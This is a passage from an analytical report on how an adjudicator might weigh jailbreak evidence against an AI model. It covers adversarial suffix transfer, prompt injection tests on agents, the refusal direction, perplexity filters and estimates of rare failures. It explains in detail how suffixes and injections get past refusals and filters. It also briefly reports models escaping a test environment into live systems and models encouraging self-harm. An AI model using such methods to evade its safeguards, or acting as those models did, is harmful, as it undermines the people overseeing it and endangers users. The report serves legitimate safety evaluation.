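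State-backed hackers have not needed much more sophisticated methods. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that groups with ties to China and North Korea began by giving Gemini false personas, such as a senior security auditor. Google calls this "a simple form of prompt injection". Some actors also experimented with a plug-in that feeds a model material from more than 85,000 real software vulnerabilities so that it analyzes code more like an expert. Like Exhibit B, the plug-in relies on in-context learning, but it was meant to make the model more skilled, and nothing in Google's account suggests that it weakened refusals.

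The security company Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* describes more sophisticated attackers. It finds that jailbreaks are becoming repeatable workflows in which attackers disguise requests, send them to different models, test the results and try again. Bitsight drew on underground forums and markets, where people may show off methods they rarely use, while Talos read what attackers had typed. Both companies sell security products, so neither has much reason to play down the threat.

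No provider can rule out suffix searches from its logs. The search runs on the attacker's own hardware with an open-weight model, so the provider would see only the finished string, and only if it kept and examined the conversation containing it.

### Knocking over the stop sign

Well before chatbots, researchers were arguing about how attackers really behave. In 2018 many papers tried to protect image classifiers from tiny, computed changes to a picture. They often justified this work by saying that somebody might subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and always fools the classifier.

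Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers have to keep fixed. A spammer can write any message as long as it still contains the advertisement. Somebody illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or distort the video as long as viewers can still enjoy it. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which the attacker needed the change to be invisible.

Their reasoning helps both sides when applied to the exhibits. A person who wants a synthesis route needs only a useful answer, so they have no reason to prefer gibberish to a simple lie, which helps the laboratory. But State A can say that strangeness alone would not put them off, since they have no reason to avoid gibberish unless a filter looks for it.

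Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) gave evidence for the claim in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector had been unable to classify confidently in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

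In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues also described a contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-placed teams used 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues criticize researchers for ignoring the money and effort that attacks take. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. At the end of the slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

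Later work repeats the claim for other systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders have neither its gradients nor any intended way to query it. Those reasons do not apply well to the accused model, because anyone with an account can query it, and anyone can download its open-weight relative and compute gradients on that.

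### Why expensive attacks can be missing from the logs

Gilmer and Apruzzese assume that attackers use the easiest method that works. The best reply to them is that logs would then show which method is easiest now, but not what attackers would do if that method stopped working.

A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose a method takes *S* minutes to set up and *t* minutes per attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If attempts are independent, the average time to get *k* useful answers is:

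*T*(*k*) = *S* + *k* × *t* / *p*

The table uses invented setup times and the success rates from the invented case. It assumes that each attempt takes one minute and that every success is useful.

| Method | Setup | Success rate | Time for 1 answer | Time for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibit C | None | 12% | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| Exhibit A, copied | None | 6% | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
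| Exhibit B | 8 hours | 41% | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Exhibit A, searched for | 40 hours | 6% | 40 hours | 68 hours |

An attacker who wants one answer will lie about having permission. Exhibit B is the fastest method only for an attacker who wants more than about 80 answers. If most attackers want only a few answers, almost all the attacks in the logs would be false claims of permission, even though every other method also works.

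If the laboratory then trains the model to ignore such claims, and somebody has posted the suffix online, copying it becomes the fastest way to get one answer, at 17 minutes. The laboratory could not have foreseen this from logs recorded before the change. Attackers can also pay somebody else to do the setup. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that underground services were reselling access to jailbroken commercial models, which spreads the cost over many customers.

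The laboratory can fairly answer that attackers can change models instead of methods. Biasini describes an attacker who, after one model refused, switched to an uncensored one that did the work. If that is the usual response, few people will search for an adversarial suffix to use on the accused model. But this answer holds only if the uncensored model is good enough for the attacker's purpose. An attacker who needs the best available help with chemistry may have no alternative to the accused model if it is the most capable one, so the laboratory's answer is weakest in that case.

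The adjudicator should give the Talos findings full weight when judging Exhibit C, but little weight as a reason to dismiss Exhibits A and B. An attack that nobody has used yet can still show that safeguards are inadequate if it takes little effort to mount, and all three exhibits fall into the lowest band of the Common Criteria scale.

### States, and attackers with AI agents

A state can afford attacks that a criminal cannot, such as trying to steal a laboratory's model weights, but there is little public evidence that states do this. Google (2026) said in February that it had not seen direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient groups that often work for governments), though it had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models by querying them. However, a successful theft might go unnoticed.

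Whether state attackers matter depends on whom the red line is meant to stop. A state that wants chemical weapons can employ chemists, so a chatbot's help makes less difference to it than to a small group of amateurs. An adversarial suffix that needs stolen weights is a residual vulnerability in the Common Criteria sense if the drafters were worried about amateurs, but it may be a serious failure if they were worried about hostile governments.

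Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that the gap between the two kinds of attacker is also closing. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified for the first time a criminal group that it believes used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown software flaw. By November, it was describing a move from basic prompting to teams of AI agents that work on their own. Mascellino mentions one example, Hephaestus, a toolkit that had more than a dozen agents with different roles and ran hacking campaigns unattended.

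These examples concern attacks on ordinary computer systems. The *ADVERSA* experiment showed that jailbreaking also suits automation, because software can check whether an attempt succeeded. An agent that can run a published suffix search, fix the errors and test the results would spare its user most of the learning. Exhibit A's score for expertise would then fall from 3 to 0, and its total from 9 to 6.

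Skill may still matter for a while. Biasini reports that novices using AI made working malicious tools with limited functions and struggled to improve them, while experts built far more sophisticated ones. But a suffix search is a narrower task than building a hacking platform, and a novice needs it to work only once.

AI would do less to lower the score of the suffix from secret weights. Even if it cut the scores for both time and expertise to zero, the attacker would still need critical knowledge, difficult access and specialised equipment. Those total 11 + 10 + 4 = 25, which is just enough to remain Beyond High. That holds only as long as AI does not make the weights easier to reach. Biasini cites an incident, disclosed by OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into live systems. The testers had relaxed the models'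 safeguards, and the incident does not show that criminals can steal weights this way, but it makes it less safe to assume a high score for access.

Because these costs are falling, the adjudicator should score an attack as of a specific date. If State A alleges that the laboratory released the model without adequate safeguards, the adjudicator should score each exhibit based on the tools attackers had at the time of release. If State A alleges that the laboratory still offers the model without adequate safeguards, the adjudicator should consider the tools attackers have now, and a safeguard that was adequate at release may no longer be.

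## Testing whether the attack works on the accused model

Exhibit A got a low score for difficulty because State A could search for the suffix on the laboratory's published model. An attacker without the accused model's secret weights can use this shortcut only if the suffix also works on that model. Testing the suffix on different developers' models helps to show what the attack exploits. If it works on several, they probably share a weakness, but if it works on only one, it may depend on a quirk that the developer's next update would remove by accident.

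### Transfer rates in 2023 and 2024

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight models, and tried them on five hosted models with 388 held-out requests:

| Hosted model | Bare request | One suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
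| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Exhibit A is a single suffix, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. The scoring for PaLM 2 was also lenient, because an attack counted as a success if any of eight replies complied.

The rates vary so much that an adjudicator could learn very little from the average. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which Zou and colleagues suggest might explain why the suffixes worked so well on the GPT models. If so, even a loose connection between two models can help an attack transfer, and the laboratory's two models are more closely related.

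A suffix's success on the model used to find it is a poor guide to its success on other models. When Zou and colleagues searched on four Vicuna and Guanaco models at once, transfer to other models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, probably because the suffix had overfitted to the source models. Suffixes can also work better on a model other than the one used to find them. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), optimized suffixes succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama 2 but on 17% when reused on GPT-4.

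An attack that fails to transfer can also be easy to fix. One of Zou's co-authors reworded by hand the requests that had still failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. They first titled their paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and later gave it a more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Their results are consistent with the table above, in which one model resisted almost every suffix. They also mean that State A can't cite success on one model as evidence about another.

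### Suffixes against newer models

The most detailed recent test concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used 80 task pairs, each combining a user's ordinary task with an action the attacker wants. In one pair, the user asks who else is invited to an event, and the calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email somebody. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action, which avoids the grading disputes that affect jailbreak tests.

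Hofer and colleagues compared two ways of writing the hidden text. A gradient search, which requires access to the target model's weights, surrounded the attacker's instruction with 30 tokens of gibberish. In a black-box search, which doesn't require the weights, GPT-5 wrote injections in ordinary language and revised them after seeing how the target responded. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the gradient search succeeded 24.1% of the time at best, and the black-box search 45.2%.

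To measure transfer, they took the gibberish found on Qwen3-4B and tried it on seven other models without any further search. They used 20 task pairs, keeping only injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once, so the rates for the source model are higher here than in the main test:

| Model | Gibberish fitted to one task pair | Gibberish fitted to many task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
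| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks kept between 35% and 76% of their success rate within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times as large, but they nearly always failed on models outside it. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training block transfer more than differences in size do. They also cite a large public competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen failed on every closed model.

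However, they searched on only one source model, and acknowledge that searching on several at once, as Zou and colleagues did, might have improved transfer. GPT-5 was also vulnerable to direct attack, despite the low transfer. When they ran the black-box search directly on GPT-5, it succeeded only 4.7% of the time, but at least one of four separate attempts worked on 30% of the task pairs.

An adjudicator can't apply these rates directly to requests for forbidden knowledge. An agent's user might properly ask it to send an email, so an injection has to make the model treat a stranger's instruction as its user's. A suffix on a weapons request has to get past refusal training instead. Injection is harder in one respect, because the agent must use the right tool with the right details. GPT-5 often avoided the attack by asking for more information. The contrast between related and unrelated models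 is more useful to the adjudicator than the exact percentages.

### Why some suffixes transfer

Researchers can look for the cause in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers with which it represents a text. Suppose **a**(*x*) is the list for a text *x* at a chosen stage of the calculation. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

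**v** = average **a**(harmful requests) − average **a**(harmless requests)

The result, **v**, is the refusal direction. Earlier experiments had found that adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, while removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. The product **a**(*x*) · **v** measures how strongly a text triggers it. If *x* is the request and *s* the suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is:

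push = **a**(*x*) · **v** − **a**(*x* + *s*) · **v**

As an invented example, suppose a model refuses whenever the product is above 5. A suffix that lowers the product by 7 would bring a request that scores 10 down to 3, so the model would not refuse it, but a request that scores 14 would only drop to 7 and would still be refused. Real models have no such sharp threshold, and the same suffix lowers the product more for some requests than for others.

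Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this account on four small open models. They made 10,000 suffixes for each model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the requests it was not made for. A stronger push was associated with more success in all four models. In their combined analysis, a push one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on a Qwen model and about 3 on Llama 3.2. Requests that triggered the refusal direction more strongly were harder to jailbreak in three of the models, and in Vicuna this mattered more than the push.

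Similarity of meaning was a much weaker predictor, since a suffix made for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another if the two were about similar subjects. State A therefore can't assume that a suffix that works on one question about nerve agents will work on another, and has to test it on each.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests to the same model. Ball and colleagues also tested suffixes across Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2, and how hard they pushed against the refusal direction again predicted which ones succeeded. Too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 to find a pattern. The refusal direction is a plausible shared weakness because all four models had one, but it differs between models, so a string that pushes hard against one model's refusal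 direction may barely affect another's.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) approached the same problem in *AnchorRep* by measuring how similarly pairs of models represent harmful requests. Within a model family, similarity strongly predicted suffix transfer (rank correlation 0.91). Between families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. Similar representations may explain transfer within a family, but they can't explain transfer in general.

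Image attacks are almost entirely specific to the model they were optimized on. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* reports even partial transfer in only two situations: between models that started out identical but had slightly different training data, and between successive versions of a single model. An adjudicator who sees an image attack work on the accused model and a close relative therefore shouldn't infer that it would work on other models.

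### Evidence for better transfer

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports much higher success rates than Hofer and colleagues found. Rajput and Subramanyam trained software on successful suffixes from three families of open models so that it could generate new ones almost instantly. The new suffixes succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of those to GPT-4o, although none of the training suffixes came from either model.

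Those rates count a request as a success if any of 100 suffixes worked. If every suffix had the same chance *q* of working on every request, then:

1 − (1 − *q*)^100 = 0.45

This gives a *q* of about 0.6%. The average chance would be higher if some requests were easier than others, so 0.6% is a minimum, but the 45% is still weak evidence about any one suffix. On Llama 2 13B, Rajput and Subramanyam measured a success rate of 96% with 100 suffixes and 5% with a single suffix. Their result is much more useful for judging what a persistent attacker could do than for judging Exhibit A, which is a single suffix.

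In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a single improved suffix found on Vicuna succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also beat earlier methods on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, but its success rates there were low. In both papers, the hosted model with the highest rate was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Zou and colleagues had already jailbroken in 2023. Neither paper tested GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so neither contradicts the rates of under 2%.

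Readable attacks seem to transfer better than gibberish. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 simulated conversations that had received the maximum harm score on an open-weight OpenAI model and replayed them word for word on hosted models. On Gemini 3 Flash, 70% scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm, and 22.5% got the maximum. Averaged across two Claude models, the figures were 16.2% and 6.2%. These attacks resemble Exhibits B and C more than Exhibit A. The results suggest that the laboratory can't dismiss transfer in general, even though gibberish rarely transfers. However, the 40 conversations were the most successful of a larger set.

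The strongest claim comes from CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 podcast interview with Matt Fredrikson, who heads the security company Gray Swan AI. The show notes mention jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but don't name the systems or give dates or success rates. Fredrikson was one of Zou's co-authors, so the phrase may refer to the 2023 results, in which case it adds no new evidence. If it refers to current systems, State A would need to see the underlying tests before relying on the claim.

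### Rules for the test

The adjudicator should require State A to demonstrate each exhibit on the version of the model named in the accusation. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes with high success rates on a base model never worked on lightly retrained variants of it. An attack might therefore work on last year's version, or on a copy that somebody else has modified, but fail on the accused version, or the reverse.

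How well an attack transfers between models also depends on the software around them. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents that store information between sessions. The researchers optimized the attacks on GPT-5-mini and reused them on GPT-5. The success rate fell from 80% to 70% with one kind of memory and from 85% to zero with another. Since the two models were the same in both cases, knowing how they are related would not have been enough to predict how well an attack would transfer.

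Unless the red line concerns capability, the main test should run with the laboratory's safeguards on. Anthropic, for example, runs separate AI classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. A suffix that makes a model answer may still fail if a classifier blocks the answer before it reaches the user. If State A tested through an interface without the filters that ordinary users face, it has shown a weakness in the model but not in the whole product. The adjudicator can run the exhibits with and without the filters, which also shows how much the laboratory depends on them.

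A laboratory that claims an attack does not transfer needs enough tests to support the claim. If the attack fails on all 100 requests, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the true success rate is 3.7%, the same as for the bare requests. To bring that limit below 1%, the laboratory would need at least 381 failures and no successes. It should also vary the test, because Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found in *Beyond Suffixes* that trying the same string in a second position in the prompt could raise transfer by up to 49 percentage points. The 49-point gain was on Vicuna, which complies with many harmful requests anyway, so the string's position may not explain all of it.

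An open-weight model may still be vulnerable when suffixes found on other models clearly fail to transfer to it, because attackers have its gradients and can search for suffixes on the model itself. Eddoubi and colleagues found that suffixes from four other open models worked on Llama 2 at most 1% of the time, which would make it look like the safest of the five if only transfer were tested. But suffixes found on Llama 2 itself worked on 41% of requests.

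Gradients may not be the most important part of this advantage. Hofer and colleagues found that proposing random token changes worked about as well as following the gradient, as long as the program could use the weights to measure whether each change helped. A developer therefore can't protect a published model just by making its gradients misleading.

A hosted model can also resist suffixes developed on other models while remaining vulnerable to attacks made for it. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained five models to represent harmful requests differently from other models. On Mistral, this cut the success rate of transferred suffixes from 36% to 1.1%, and the other four did at least as well. But a black-box search run directly on the retrained Llama 3 still succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 50% before retraining.

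Skilled testers seem to find direct attacks easily. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April 2026. A jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 also took only hours to develop. The adjudicator should therefore treat a failed transfer as evidence about only one route of attack. If the red line concerns safeguards, the evidence must also include direct black-box tests.

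### Exhibit A on the accused model

If State A's testers used the normal interface with the safeguards on, Exhibit A's 6 successes out of 100 rebut the laboratory's complaint that they attacked a different model. The testers used the published related model to search for adversarial inputs, but they got the answers from the accused model, and anyone with an account could do the same. The six successes still need to be checked for grading errors and for the effect of neutral filler.

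State A should also report how often the suffix works on the relative. In Hofer and colleagues' test, gibberish fitted to many tasks kept 47% to 76% of its success when transferred between models in the Qwen family. If Exhibit A kept a similar share, its success rate on the relative would be about 8% to 13%, and the accused model would have most of the same weakness. If the rate on the relative were 60%, the accused model would have kept only a tenth of the weakness, and the laboratory could argue that later training or filters had fixed most of the problem. The Qwen figures come from a different kind of attack, so they can't replace testing the suffix on the relative.

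The adjudicator can try the same suffix on unrelated models to find out whether they share the weakness. If it works on them about as often, the laboratory has some support for saying that the problem is industry-wide. If it fails on all of them, the weakness is probably specific to the laboratory's own family of models. The decision to publish the related model would then matter more, because it gave attackers the model to search on. The test cannot rank developers, because a fair comparison needs an equally thorough search against each developer's models.

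The laboratory could measure how strongly the suffix pushes the accused model away from refusal, which State A cannot do. The adjudicator would compare this push with that of 20 random tokens on the same model, and with the suffix's push on the relative. A strong push on both models would suggest that the suffix exploits the same weakness in each. If the suffix pushed the accused model no harder than random tokens did, the six successes would need another explanation, for example that the model only barely refuses those requests. Ball and colleagues' evidence comes from four small models, so this measurement should only supplement the success rates.

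If the laboratory blocks the exact string in Exhibit A, the adjudicator should ask State A for new suffixes from the same search method and test those too. Blocking one string does little to stop the attack, because software can generate a hundred others in under a second.

State A might also accuse the laboratory of crossing the red line with the published relative. For that accusation, the adjudicator should set aside the six successes on the accused model and examine a search run directly on the relative. Filters on the laboratory's servers would not count in its defense, because people who download the weights can run the model without them. The laboratory could rely only on safeguards that remain in the weights, such as refusal training, and would have to show how well these withstand an attacker with unlimited time to search on the model.

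## Measuring how far the input lies from ordinary use

The 20 tokens of gibberish in Exhibit A can work on the model under review without ever affecting an ordinary user, because nobody types them by chance. That can decide whether the model breached a red line about its tendencies, so the adjudicator needs a way to measure how unusual an input is.

### Perplexity

The standard measure of how surprising a text is to a language model is its perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is:

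perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁))

The perplexity formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave each token, then converts the average into a number of equally likely choices. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 1/16,384 instead, the perplexity would be 32.

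Ordinary English carries about four bits per token, which gives a perplexity of about 2⁴ = 16. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 typically have a perplexity of at least 128,000, because no model can predict them better than by guessing. An optimized suffix usually lies in between, because the search doesn't choose its tokens at random.

Perplexity can therefore help a filter catch gibberish, but it is a poor test of whether an input is natural. Exhibit C is an ordinary sentence, and a language model probably wrote Exhibit B's dialogues, so both would have low perplexity. Optimized prompts can be fluent too. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that bring out a chosen behavior in another model. The prompts were readable and had a 100% success rate on part of a standard set of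 harmful requests. Like State A's suffix, they came from a deliberate search, but a perplexity filter would not detect this.

Harmless text can also have high perplexity, as with error logs, access keys, code in obscure programming languages, and messages in languages that are rare in the training data, such as Hmong. An adjudicator who treated high perplexity as proof of an attack would misclassify many Hmong speakers' ordinary messages as attacks.

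Perplexity is based on an average over the whole input, so a short suffix can go undetected in a long one. Suppose each token of a 20-token suffix carries 14 bits, for a perplexity of about 16,000. Adding a 60-token request in ordinary English lowers the average to 6.5 bits and the perplexity to about 91. If the suffix were inside a 2,000-token document, the perplexity would be about 17, compared with 16 for the English alone. The adjudicator should measure perplexity over short stretches of each exhibit and record which model was used, since the same text may have a high perplexity under one model and a low one under another.

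### How often ordinary use leads to a forbidden reply

A tendency line concerns the model's behavior, so a better question is how often ordinary inputs produce the forbidden output. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day and one in ten million leads to a forbidden reply:

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100 forbidden replies a day

A test of a few thousand requests would almost certainly miss this failure. To bring the upper limit of the Wilson interval below one in ten million, the laboratory would need about 38 million ordinary requests with no forbidden replies.

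The suffix is at the other extreme. There are 128,000²⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, so the chance of typing a given one at random is about 1 in 10^102. People don't type tokens at random, so the exact figure means little, but the suffix will matter only if somebody searches for it or copies it from somebody who did.

However, the rarity of an exact string can't be the whole test. At four bits per token, a typical 20-token English sentence has a probability of about 1 in 2⁸⁰, or 1 in 10²⁴, so a service with a billion requests a day would almost never see that exact sentence either. The model's reply to it still matters, because people constantly send similar sentences and the model probably treats them alike.

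The adjudicator should therefore estimate how common the whole category is. For Exhibit C, the category is every forbidden request that comes with a claim of permission. Suppose one request in ten million in the laboratory's logs fits that description. At a billion requests a day, that is 100 such requests, and Exhibit C's 12% success rate would give 12 forbidden replies a day. For Exhibit A, the category is every string that would have the same effect. Even if one random string in 10^50 worked, a billion random strings a day would succeed only once in 10^41 days.

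Anthropic has built a method called abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories that each describe a large set of individual queries. Anthropic's reason is that fixed sets of handwritten prompts are too small to catch rare failures, while prompt optimization tends to find specific adversarial queries that are unlikely to appear in that form in ordinary use.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

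Nobody can have chemists check the replies to 38 million requests, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities from fewer tests.

A rare failure may come from an unlikely reply to a common request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

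An automated grader judged those replies, 10,000 for each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests at least once even if none of the replies were harmful. Olmo's figure is much lower, so the grader's error rate on Olmo's replies was probably lower than that, but people still need to check the results for the other models.

Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to estimate these probabilities, called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful replies common, collect replies from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration:

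estimate = average of *h* × *p*(reply) / *q*(reply)

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, *p* is the reply's probability under the real model, and *q* is its probability under the altered one. If half of the altered model's replies were harmful, and each was 5,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimate would be 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of that size from just 500 replies. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports a similar reduction in the number of replies needed for another small model.

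They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so the laboratory can't measure one version of a request and assume the result holds for the others. It would also have to run the test itself or give the adjudicator access to the weights.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method better suited to someone alleging a breach. It treats the possible replies to a fixed prompt as branches of a tree, searches for harmful ones, and adds up their probabilities. If the search finds three harmful replies, each with a probability of one in a million, the true probability of harm is at least three in a million, even if the search missed others. If the search finds none, that does not prove that harmful replies are unlikely.

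A rare failure may also come from an unusual request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst request in a large deployment will be from a much smaller sample. They measure each request's elicitation probability, which is how often the model gives the forbidden reply when it receives that request repeatedly. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. They found that for large *n* it roughly follows a power law:

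−log *Q*(*n*) = *c n*^(−*k*)

They fit *c* and *k* to the ten highest values in the sample and extend the line. In the following invented example, the logarithm halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

A laboratory that tested 1,000 requests once each would probably see no failures here, but it could use the measured probabilities to anticipate failures at a larger scale.

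Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written requests for instructions to make each one. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

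Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because generating and checking many full replies takes far more work. The forecasts also extended to at most a thousand times the sample size, and they assume that future requests will resemble past ones, which fails when attackers change their methods. An adjudicator could use the method to estimate how often plainly worded requests for weapons help will succeed, but not to predict new jailbreaks.

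Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a more basic version of the problem. They asked how to estimate the probability that a particular token will be a model's top choice for the next token, when that probability is too small to measure by sampling inputs. In a talk about the work, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than those that only observe its behavior.

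One method splits a model's activations on each input into a part that favors the rare target token and a remainder, then combines each such part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the target token even if none of the inputs did. The method works properly only if the two parts vary independently.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. By contrast, searching over actual inputs often found none that produced the target, and so gave an estimate of zero for something that does happen.

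Their alternative reaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, makes variations on them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If 10% pass each of seven stages, the estimate is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. This method usually did better than Wu and Hilton's when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the tendency of Wu and Hilton's method to overestimate could be an advantage. The adjudicator would have to decide which error is worse before choosing an estimate.

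These experiments used models of one to four layers and single tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. No adjudicator could yet use such a method to determine how often a large chatbot reveals a synthesis route. But the zero estimates are a reason for laboratories not to offer a failed search as proof that a model is safe.

### Searching for prompts that people might really send

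An input can be found by a search and still be natural. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, showed this in 2025 by training AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behavior. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the agents found previously unknown problems in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

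Such a search is difficult because nearly every early attempt fails, and an agent scored only on successes would have nothing to learn from. Transluce instead guides the agent with what it calls a propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly the model's responses match a written description of the behavior. The bound rises as the agent gets closer, even before the behavior is common.

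*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to six newer open-weight models and cataloged more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior, each of which a single user message can trigger. In one case, a user who was tired from scrubbing the kitchen floor asked about grout cleaner, and the model suggested an intimate encounter. Some behaviors appeared in 1% of responses to a prompt, and others appeared consistently.

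The search also exploited grading mistakes. For example, an early grader for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the transcripts and revised the grading rules until the grader agreed with the reviewers.

These results weaken the case for any rule that excludes an input just because an automated search found it. If State A had used such an agent to find a plain question that made the accused model describe a nerve agent, the laboratory couldn't dismiss the question as unnatural. But the adjudicator would still need the laboratory's logs to estimate how often users send similar prompts, because a 1% failure rate on a given prompt doesn't measure that.

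*BLOOM WILT* argues that a failure's probability is less useful than an example the model would actually have produced, because developers can inspect the example for the cause and train on it. That is true for developers fixing a model, but an adjudicator deciding what the model tends to do also needs the probability.

### The case for counting every input

Some researchers would reject measuring naturalness at all, because even one failure may be unacceptable. Carlini and colleagues write in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that if sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, as some believe, an attack that makes such a model misaligned even once would be devastating. Carlini makes the same point about current chatbots in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. They look aligned on natural inputs, but people want them to be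 aligned in the worst case.

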